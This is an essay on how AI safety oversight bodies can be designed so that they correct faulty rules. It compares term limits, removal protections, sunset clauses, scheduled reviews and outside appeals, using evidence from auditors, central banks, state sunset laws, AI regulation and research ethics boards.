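Rotating members also leaves the staff in place. At many US universities, compliance staff dealt with most research applications before the ethics board met, so rotating the professors on the board would have changed little. It might even have made the staff more powerful, since new members would have needed them to explain how things work.

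### Length, renewal, staggering and removal

People use "term limits" loosely for several different arrangements. Term length is how long a member serves before someone must decide again who fills the seat. Renewability determines whether the same member can be chosen again. Staggered terms end in different years, so only part of the body changes at once. Protection from removal stops anyone from ending a term early without a serious reason, such as misconduct.

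Consider a body of nine, where five votes make a majority and nobody may serve twice.

| Term | Seats that change | Time until a majority is new | Average experience just after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, all ending together | Nine every year | One year | None |
| Three years, all ending together | Nine every third year | Up to three years | None |
| Three years, staggered | Three every year | Two years | One year |
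| Nine years, staggered | One every year | Five years | Four years |

On a nine-member body with staggered three-year terms, three members are new after one year and six after two. With staggered nine-year terms, new members become a majority only after five years. Slower rotation preserves much more knowledge, but it could also let the body defend a bad rule for much longer.

Term length also affects how much power the appointer has. A chief executive who fills every vacancy and stays for four years can choose all nine members if they serve three-year terms. If they serve staggered nine-year terms, the executive can choose only four, one short of a majority.

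Term limits work as planned only if members leave on schedule, and they often don't. Nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 over a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). An appointer who benefits from a vacancy can leave it open, so a good rule sets a deadline for filling it or lets the departing member stay until a successor arrives.

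Even the faster rotation schedules are slow compared with AI progress. About six months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, it could no longer rule out that its next model was Critical. A body with staggered three-year terms takes two years to get a new majority. Rotation can make a body less attached to its rules in general, but it will rarely happen soon enough to fix a particular test.

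### Why a short renewable term can weaken independence

A one-year term is a strong check on members, but it benefits whoever decides on renewals. Suppose a company's leadership renews every member who agrees with it and drops 20% of dissenters each year. Someone who dissents every year must be renewed eight times to serve a ninth year, which has a probability of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The company never has to dismiss anyone, and each decision not to renew can look like ordinary turnover. Members who understand this may also soften their objections.

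Italy's old rules on auditors allow a fairly direct test of whether the chance of reappointment affects oversight. For decades, a listed Italian company appointed its audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, after which the firm had to leave. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) expected auditors to be more accommodating while they could still be renewed, and found that auditors did become more conservative in the last three years, when they could not. By then the auditors had also known the company for at least six years, so experience could explain part of the difference. Italy later switched to a single nine-year appointment.

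Joanna Shepherd (2009) found a similar pattern in US state supreme courts, where judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to side with that branch when it was a party to a case. A safety committee has fewer decisions to study than a court, but its members would face much the same temptation if the company whose releases they judged also decided whether to reappoint them.

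A single long term removes the temptation to please the appointer, but the body may be stuck for years with someone who turns out to be lazy or wrong. Members who can't be reappointed also have to think about their next job, and employers in AI safety are often the companies they oversee. A ban on working for those companies for a year or two after their term would help, though it would discourage some good candidates.

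### What the Federal Reserve shows about removal

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the usual model of long terms. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recommended some of its protections to AI companies. The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, and a governor who has served a full term can't be reappointed. If nobody left early, a president would fill two seats in four years and need eight years to choose a majority. Governors often leave early, so presidents usually fill more seats than this. The chair serves a renewable four-year term in that role, so the most influential member may still want the president to reappoint them as chair.

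These terms would mean little if the president could fire governors for setting interest rates higher than the president wanted. In August 2025, Donald Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook, alleging mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2026 that Cook could stay, because Trump had not given her sufficient notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court also found the governors' protection constitutional.

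On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, despite laws that require a cause (Fortune, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies affected. The commissioners' staggered five-year terms are still in law, but a president who dislikes a majority of them no longer has to wait for those terms to end.

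The ruling concerns the president's power over the executive branch, so it doesn't stop an AI company from promising to remove overseers only for cause, but it makes government a less reliable model. If Congress gave the leaders of a new AI safety agency long, staggered terms, those terms would probably protect them from a president much less than Caputo could have expected in 2024.

A promise to remove members only for cause also needs a definition of cause and someone independent to apply it. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the body's charter, and ruling out removal over the substance of a member's decisions. A company could still describe a disagreement as a breach of confidentiality. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows how hard it would be for outsiders to tell the difference, which is a good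 reason to have someone other than the company decide.

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve for one year. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that one-year terms ensure frequent re-evaluation of trustees by their peers. One-year terms are also common on corporate boards, where directors often win re-election for many years.

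In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) criticise the one-year terms. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. They want AI companies to create bodies whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Their own board falls a little short of a single long term because, according to Schuett and colleagues, its members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

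The criticism only partly applies to the LTBT, because the other trustees, not the company, decide on renewals. A trustee who annoys Anthropic's chief executive can keep their seat as long as the other trustees are willing to resist pressure from the company. The one-year term would still help a majority of trustees quickly remove a minority they find troublesome.

The trust has had considerable turnover so far. Only one of its five original trustees remained by the time Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Of the other four, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano had stepped down because of other roles in AI policy, and Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms when Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The trustees who now advise on the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore have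 little reason to defend its original text. They may also know less about the reasons behind it, and they have to learn much of that from the company.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends more heavily on the company. Caputo, writing about an earlier version of the Preparedness Framework, noted that membership rotated yearly, that members had no protection from removal, and that the chief executive appointed them in consultation with the board. He worried that the group would not build much institutional memory. Under the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still cited in 2026 for its rules on releases, members serve one-year terms, and leadership can re-appoint them for "continuity of knowledge and experience". The framework no longer mentions consulting the board on appointments.

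Re-appointment can reduce the loss of institutional memory that Caputo feared, but members then depend on leadership every year to keep their seats. The chair matters most, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can therefore change the group's advice by replacing one person, so the table's majority calculations hardly apply. OpenAI says it expects the role of chair to rotate, but not how often.

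Caputo proposed protection from removal, board approval of appointments, and separate funding for the safety teams. Longer terms alone would achieve less, since leadership can overrule the group or decide without it. But a secure member could keep giving unwelcome advice, which the board's safety committee might then read. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so it will soon have a chance to change these terms.

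### When members choose their successors

The company chose the LTBT's first trustees, and the trustees have chosen the rest after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Members of Meta's Oversight Board also play a large part in choosing new members. Schuett and colleagues favour this approach because a company that controls later appointments can gradually change a board's direction.

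A body can replace all its members and still keep its opinions. Suppose five of nine members support a faulty rule and four want to change it. Three seats open each year, and a majority of the whole body chooses each replacement. If supporters of the rule always choose people who agree with them, after three years all the original members will have left, but all nine new members will support the rule, making it harder to change than before.

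In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found signs of a similar problem in science. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

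The stars had seldom blocked newcomers directly, for example as journal editors or members of grant committees. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Newcomers were also less likely to enter where a star's surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding and publication. If the same is true of a safety committee, retiring the founder will help much less when the founder's former students fill the other seats.

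A term limit is a weaker intervention than a scientist's death, because a retired committee member may still advise the company or phone old colleagues. New committee members also have to be appointed, whereas new scientists could bring their own ideas without anyone's permission. It would therefore be sensible to let existing members choose who fills some seats, but not a majority. A national academy or a government institute could choose the others, provided that it didn't just ask the company for names.

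### Evidence from auditors, bank supervisors and legislatures

Governments require auditors to rotate because long relationships may make them too friendly with the companies they audit, and people want rotation on AI committees for the same reason. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. The European Union normally requires a new firm after ten years.

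The results for audit partners are mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found in Chinese data that auditors required corrections to accounts before publication more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This fits the Argentine bank, where officers reported more bad news when they expected a successor. However, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found little sign in US regulators' data that audit quality declined over a partner's tenure or improved with a new partner's fresh look. The US firms seem to have worked hard to prevent disruption when partners changed, which might have hidden some effects.

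Changing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. In Italy, Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that new firms spent about 17% more hours than normal on the first audit. Even so, the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. A new member of an AI safety committee lacks the large profession and slow-changing standards that auditors can rely on, so learning the job could easily take most of a three-year term.

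Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule that the banks don't control, so Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often when their turn came. Banks in states with more lenient supervisors failed more often. The researchers found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. They attributed the difference mainly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to those supervisors' resources.

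Alternation made the leniency visible but didn't get rid of it, which may be the more useful lesson for AI. If two competent teams took turns judging a company's models, and one found serious problems twice as often, the company's board would know to ask why. There were hundreds of bank examinations to compare, but an AI company may have only a few major releases a year, so it would often be better for both teams to judge the same model separately, at least occasionally.

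US state legislatures are the clearest example of how term limits can cause a body to lose knowledge. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the 1990s, partly to bring in new kinds of people. John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief (2006) surveyed legislators in all fifty states and found that the limits had almost no effect on the demographics or ideology of those who won seats. The same voters were still choosing, so they elected similar people. But power over legislation shifted from committee chairs and party leaders to governors and government agencies. Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser (2004) found that California's legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget and did much less to oversee the executive.

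Unlike members of safety committees, legislators have to win elections and deal with hundreds of subjects. The shift in power probably still carries over to safety committees, and may be worse in a small one. Legislators can get advice from lobbyists, newspapers and their own staff, but a new member of an AI company's committee may have nobody to ask except the company.

### Rotation with too few experts

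A nine-member body with staggered, non-renewable three-year terms needs 30 new members every decade, while one with nine-year terms needs ten. Finding 30 may be impossible in a field where few people understand dangerous-capability tests and many of those work for AI companies or have money in them. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues already considered the relevant expertise scarce. Christiano has held roles at OpenAI, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the US government, and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. He may well be an excellent choice each time, but a field that needs the same person in so many roles has too few experts to use them up quickly.

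Six-year terms would be a reasonable compromise for such a body. If three seats changed every two years, the body would need 15 new members a decade and have a new majority after four years. Experts could return after some time away, which would increase the supply of candidates without letting anyone serve continuously. New members could sit in for a few months before they got a vote. The body should also record why it adopted each rule and what evidence would justify dropping it, so that newcomers don't have to rely on the company's memory.

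A smaller body can get part of the benefit of rotation without replacing anyone. When someone complains about a test, the members who wrote it can explain their reasons and then leave the decision to the others. In a committee of five, this might leave only two or three people to judge a difficult technical question, and they may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague they still work with. But stepping aside requires almost no extra resources, and members can do it as soon as the complaint arrives.

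## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Stepping aside only helps once someone has complained, and a rule can be useless for years without annoying anyone enough to complain. An oversight body can set a date on which it must review the rule, whether or not anyone has complained.

The most important thing about such a date is what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends a rule or body on the date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review obliges someone to re-examine the rule by then, but the rule stays in force even if they don't. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) draws the same distinction between temporary and permanent laws. If the useless cyber test had a sunset clause, the committee would have to vote to keep it. With only a scheduled review, the committee could miss the deadline and keep running the test.

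### How a sunset review works

The idea of giving agencies an expiry date is older than the term "sunset law". William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, told President Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years, before the industry it regulated could capture it. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, quotes Douglas's recollection that Roosevelt would roar with delight and then do nothing. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1982.

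Texas has one of the most developed systems of expiry dates and scheduled reviews. The legislature writes an expiry date into the law governing each agency, usually twelve years ahead. As the date approaches, the agency submits a report evaluating itself. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then spend three to eight months examining the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. The commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, and has about 30 staff. The staff publish their recommendations, and the agency replies at a public hearing where anyone else may also testify. About a month later, the commission votes on each recommendation, and its decisions go into a bill. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue the agency, the agency has a year to close.

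An expiry date reverses the usual advantage in a legislature, where stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. McNeely points out in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* that an agency and its allies can normally keep an unwelcome reform stuck in committee. Once the agency has an expiry date, they need a bill to renew it, and their critics can bargain over the bill's contents.

### What the states' sunset laws achieved

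Most agencies survive their reviews.

| Where and when | Reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since 1977 | 603 | 42 agencies and programmes abolished; 54 more abolished with their work moved or merged |
| All states with sunset reviews, 1976–1989 | Not given | About 13% of reviewed agencies ended |
| Eleven states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 boards or laws ended (21%) |
| South Carolina, about 1978–1998 | 117 | Two minor agencies ended |

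The Texas figures come from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, and McNeely reports the national figure. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) compiles the results for the eleven states. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounts for 79 of the 104 endings, and without it the share falls to 11%. The Texas total counts some agencies several times because they are reviewed repeatedly, so an agency's chance of ending at some point is higher than its chance in any one review.

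By 1990, twelve of the 36 states had stopped using the process. McMurtry lists reasons including the money and time it took, heavy lobbying, few closures and little public interest. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), South Carolina's auditors recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but the state ended only two, and the legislature dropped the process in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they saved. Texas nearly dropped the process in 1993. Governor Ann Richards called it "the lobbyists' full-employment act" and complained that lobbyists were using the review of the state's insurance regulator to undo her reforms.

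But closures are a poor measure of whether a review corrects mistakes, because a good review will often keep an agency and change its rules. In 2018 and 2019, the Texas reviewers found that the state was still regulating alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935. The reforms that followed cut the number of types of licences and permits from 75 to 36. About 80% of the Texas sunset commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. The commission is reporting on its own success, so its claim to have returned $17 for every dollar spent deserves some caution. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 comparison by Jonathan Waller that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

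### The end of the Texas Lottery Commission

In 2025, Texas used its sunset review process to end the commission that had run its lottery for three decades. Two years earlier, a single group had bought 99% of the nearly 26 million possible combinations in one draw and won $95 million. Legislators accused the commission of tolerating illegal online ticket sales, and the sunset reviewers had found that the commission often played a "passive role" in important work. The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025) reported that legislators had left both bills to renew the commission untouched for months. They instead passed a bill that moved the lottery to the state's licensing department from 1 September.

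Most of the commission's employees kept the same jobs in the same office, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Lottery Commission Rule Transfer* shows that all of the old commission's rules moved to the new department. But the legislature changed some important rules, banning online sales and limiting a buyer to 100 tickets at a time.

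Some legislators had wanted to abolish the lottery too. They gave up because the state's budget relied on the roughly $2 billion a year the lottery provides for schools, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025) explains. The lottery will now expire in September 2029 unless the legislature renews it, but the deadline may carry little threat while the schools need the money.

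The expiry date therefore helped to correct two faulty policies, though the scandal probably helped more. The expiry date barely changed who does the work. A government that abolished its AI safety institute would likely also end up relying on many of the same people, because it would still need the few who knew how to test the models, and they might keep using their favourite tests.

### A claim that sunset laws make states much richer

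*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, makes far larger claims for sunset laws. It uses state data from 1963 to 2021 to estimate that these laws raised economic output by $14,000 per person, or 59.8%. Quandt and Jones compared the change in output after a state adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not adopted one. This method reveals the law's effect only if, after adjusting for the differences they could measure, output in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law.

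As a second method, they compared each state with a weighted mixture of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain under this method, of about $3,000 per person. Since 1991, new administrative rules in Tennessee have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them.

In a later summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gave a lower average of about 27%, or $9,000 per person, within ten years. He added that the effect became meaningfully smaller when the researchers left out states without a good match, and that estimates for some groups of states were small or even negative.

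Even 27% is very hard to believe. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade, in a country where output per person has normally grown by about 2% a year. If 36 states had grown that much faster at around the same time, it would be obvious in the national figures for the 1980s, and it isn't. The laws also spread so quickly that only 14 states lacked one by 1982, which left the researchers few states to compare the adopters with. Texas, Louisiana and Alaska adopted sunset laws and also produce oil, which became much more expensive in the 1970s. The researchers' adjustments may deal with some of these problems, but they probably missed something, because closing a few dozen minor boards is unlikely to make a state a quarter richer.

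Output is also a bad measure of whether a state has good safety rules. Suppose a rule costs companies $10 million a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a disaster that would do $5 billion of damage. The rule is worth $50 million a year, five times its cost. But if the state abolishes it, there is a 90% chance that no disaster happens in the next ten years, in which case a study of that decade would find that the state had gained $100 million. Many AI safety rules are meant to prevent rare disasters like this.

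Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policy reforms, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies, which makes software for reviewing regulations. The institute had already argued for stronger sunset laws in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). This background is a reason to trust Quandt's own caveats more than the institute's *New Research*, which announced that "The Evidence Is In". It doesn't show that the result is wrong, and the researchers have published their data and code so that others can check it. The study is better evidence for its more modest claim that any gains tend to come in the early rounds of review, when there is a backlog to clear.

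### Who gains when a rule is about to expire

The main objection to sunset clauses is that they give bargaining power to people who would be happy with no rule at all. In the earlier example, only the chief executive may propose changes, and the directors can only accept or reject them. Suppose the present rule has a strictness of 6, which is what the directors want, and the chief executive wants 3. Without an expiry date, the directors can reject every proposal and keep 6. If the rule is about to lapse, rejecting a proposal leaves them with no rule, a strictness of 0. The chief executive can then propose 3, and the directors will accept because 3 is closer to 6 than 0 is.

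A safety rule can also lapse when nearly everyone wants to keep it. In July 2023, the US programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. In 2019, the two chambers of Idaho's legislature were arguing over their powers to reject rules and adjourned without passing the annual bill that renewed the state's existing rules, leaving more than 8,000 pages of them about to expire. The governor reissued the ones he wanted as temporary rules and let others expire. In neither case had anyone shown beforehand that the expiring rules were faulty.

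Baugus and Bose think the main purpose of sunset laws is to give legislators bargaining power over agencies. They had expected to find that legislators used the reviews to extract favours from the industries concerned, but the evidence was weak in many states. They concluded that the threat of closure mainly helps part-time legislators influence agencies that would otherwise listen only to the governor. Texas once let its dental licensing board lapse after it failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted, so other agencies had reason to take the threat seriously. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) thinks temporary laws should be the normal choice in some fields, but concedes that they may have a political "dark side".

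The lottery shows that an expiry date doesn't always favour weaker rules. The permission to run the lottery was due to expire, so opponents of gambling could most easily accept a lapse, and they won tighter restrictions. An AI safety rule usually restricts the company instead, so an oversight body can use expiry dates more safely on its approvals than on its rules. If a committee's approval of a model ran out after six months, the company would have to return with fresh evidence, and a delay would hurt the company rather than the public.

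Another way to reduce the danger is to specify what replaces a rule if nobody renews it. If the rule in the example fell back to 5 instead of 0, the directors would accept nothing lower than 5. A stricter fallback of 7 would lead to almost the same bargain, since they would accept anything between 5 and 7. But the chief executive would have to make a proposal to get it, whereas with a fallback of 5 they could simply do nothing. For the cyber test, the fallback could require the company to treat every new model as having the dangerous ability until the committee approves a working test. This would give the company a strong incentive to help build a test, but also to press for an easy one, so somebody else would need to check it.

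*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer examine major US regulations at regular intervals and compare their actual costs and benefits with the agency's predictions. If the costs turned out to be greater, the agency would have to rescind the rule, change it or publish a new justification. A rule would stay in force if the reviewer did nothing, so the proposal is closer to a scheduled review with consequences than to a sunset clause.

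Manns considers several possible reviewers, including the agencies themselves, and thinks each agency's inspector general may be the best choice. An inspector general knows the agency but didn't write the rule, so has less reason to defend it. The proposal is untested, and Manns suggests starting with a pilot. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. An AI company could have its internal auditors or an outside firm do the reviews, as long as the safety team didn't choose them. But any reviewer would find it hard to measure the benefit of a rule against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a count of costs and benefits shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to keep the rule.

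### Whether reviews happen without the threat of expiry

In November 2020, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed that its regulations expire unless it reviewed them on time. Regulations more than ten years old would have needed a review within two years. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *HHS Proposal Adds Teeth to Requirements for Retrospective Regulatory Review* quotes the department's argument that for 40 years, attempts "short of a sunset provision" had largely failed to get agencies to review their old rules. After a change of president, the Department of Health and Human Services (2022) withdrew the rule before it took effect.

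The department was largely right about the history. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US government programmes that both committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy and systematically tried to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. They started with 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. The highway safety agency carefully studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to change one. The search was informal and may have missed some programmes, but the low number is striking because the researchers were looking for successes.

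The best of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's review of air quality standards. A 1977 law requires the agency to reassess the science behind each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the latest research, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and other officials decide whether to recommend a change. The agency has often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued it. But it has tightened some standards, relaxed others, and changed what it measures. Its standard for soot and dust originally covered all airborne particles. When research showed that smaller particles did more harm, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI body would need to make this sort of correction if it found it had been testing for the wrong danger.

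McCray and colleagues found that in all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Pressure for the strongest programmes came from outside the agencies. Officials had respectable reasons to resist. They had little money for re-examining old rules, they feared looking weak if they changed their minds, and companies are less willing to comply with a rule that may soon disappear. Public commitment to a review also gives researchers and their funders much more reason to study an existing rule, because they know that someone will use the results.

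In aviation, accidents trigger reviews, rather than fixed dates. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight in the 1970s. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. AI safety rules could benefit from both kinds of review. A scheduled review may come months after a serious incident, but if only incidents trigger reviews, a faulty test for biological weapons could stay in use until an incident exposes it.

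### Review clauses that now apply to AI

Most review clauses in AI law and standards leave the existing rule in place if nobody acts.

| Rule | Required review | If nobody acts | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act | Yearly, by the European Commission | The lists stay | First report published |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No fixed date in the Act | The code stays | No deadline yet reached |
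| Definitions in California's SB 53 | Yearly, by the state's Department of Technology | The definitions stay | Public comments collected; first report due 1 January 2027 |
| ISO standards | At least every five years, by national standards bodies | The standard normally stays | Main AI management standard not due until 2028 |
| American National Standards | Every five years, by the organisation that wrote the standard | The standard expires after ten years | Depends on each standard's date |

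Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. A broader evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. The Act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission's first yearly report appeared only around the start of June 2026, when a Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced it.

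The EU changed the Act that summer through a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The yearly report can't have prompted the bill, because the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the bill in January, months before the report came out, but it may have influenced the final negotiations. The new law did not change Article 112.

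The Commission can update some details of the Act by itself, including the list of high-risk uses, but it can't add a ban. This power lasts for five years, but unlike a rule with a sunset clause, it doesn't expire by default. It renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. If either institution ended the power, the duty to carry out yearly reviews would end too.

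The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and help with the code's revision "as appropriate", so the office decides when. By contrast, companies that sign the code and have the most advanced models must assess their own safety frameworks at least once a year.

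California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and companies the law covers. A "frontier model", for example, is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover those models until someone changes that number. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including how easily outsiders could verify that a definition applies. The review doesn't cover the duties that the law imposes on companies.

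The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change them directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature. A company therefore can't narrow a definition by persuading one official. However, correcting a bad definition takes a new law, and the department's advice could easily go unread, like the highway agency's studies.

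Standards bodies have longer experience of regular reviews. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national members vote at least every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard. That includes ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves US standards, also expects a review every five years, but a standard that nobody has revised or reaffirmed within ten years expires automatically. This combination is sensible for ordinary products because it allows for a missed deadline but not indefinite neglect. Even five years is far too long to wait before reviewing a test of AI models.

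Utah included a sunset clause in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The act was originally due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. Legislators may have learned from the first months that the duty was too broad, or businesses may have used the deadline to get a weaker law.

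Companies' own frameworks also have review clauses, but the companies can revise the text whenever they like, as Anthropic often has. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a strict fallback that required the company to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that model. But the release of Astra showed that a strict fallback is of limited use if the company bound by it also decides whether it has complied.

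## Appeals to an outside body

When a company writes a safety rule, applies it and judges its own compliance, nobody outside the company can correct its mistakes. An external appeal lets outsiders re-examine a decision or the rule behind it.

Suppose a safety committee refuses to approve a model because it failed a cyber test, and the developer wants to appeal. The appeal procedure has to specify whether employees and members of the public may also appeal, whether an appeal can challenge the test itself or only how the committee applied it, and what evidence the reviewers may consider. Reviewers who see only the committee's papers can catch a misreading, but they can't tell whether later research has discredited the test. If they accept new evidence freely, a developer can withhold its best evidence from the committee and present it on appeal. The procedure also has to specify who the reviewers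 are, whether they can approve the model or only ask the committee to reconsider, and how long each step may take.

The most important choice is whether the reviewers can act on the rule itself as well as the decision under appeal. If they decide that the cyber test is useless but can only reverse the one refusal, the test stays in the framework and the next developer fails it too. A large company will appeal each time, but a small one may give up. Reversals can even help a bad rule survive by satisfying the people most able to campaign against it. An appeal body could prevent this without the power to rewrite rules, by suspending the test or requiring the committee to publicly defend or replace it within a few weeks.

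### Ethics boards in three countries

US rules provide no outside appeal when an institutional review board (IRB) refuses a study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 46.112 Review by Institution*, university officials may reject research that the IRB has approved, but may not approve research that it hasn't approved. The Food and Drug Administration's version, eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, is the same. This stops a university from overruling its IRB to win a grant, but it also leaves nobody above the IRB who can correct an unreasonable refusal.

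Universities fill the gap in different ways. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *109.6a Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020), a researcher can appeal in writing, but the appeal goes back to the IRB, whose decision is then final. The University of Utah IRB lets investigators appeal refusals, required revisions and findings of non-compliance. Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* says all the board's actions are final and forbids researchers from contacting university officials after a denial.

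The physician Simon Whitney wants appeals against an ethics board's refusals to go to administrators, according to City Journal's review of his book *From Oversight to Overkill*. Administrators would have a reason to care about delay, but they also care about research income. Federal regulators criticised Duke in 1999 for letting officials with that interest sit on its ethics board (IRB). A second ethics board would be a better judge of these appeals.

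Canada's national policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, requires something close to this. A researcher first asks the board to reconsider, and the board must do so promptly. If it still refuses, the institution must provide an appeal committee with similar expertise and none of the original board's members. The researcher must show that the board broke its procedures or that the policy doesn't support its decision. Both sides can address the committee, but they leave before it deliberates. The committee can approve the study, reject it or ask for changes. Its decision is final within the institution, though a court may be able to review it.

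The same authority appoints both the board and the appeal committee, so both may share the institution's fear of scandal or its wish to please a famous researcher. The policy allows institutions to share appeal boards, which would give researchers a more independent hearing.

The UK sends the case to another existing committee. The Health Research Authority (HRA) runs England's research ethics committees. Its *Feedback or concerns* explains that applicants give their reasons in writing and the HRA decides whether to accept the appeal. If it does, it assigns the study to a second committee, which reads the original documents, the appeal letter and anything else the researchers add. For drug trials, the 2004 regulations as first written also allowed appeals to go to a specially appointed panel (*Schedule 4 Appeal Against Unfavourable Ethics Committee Opinion*).

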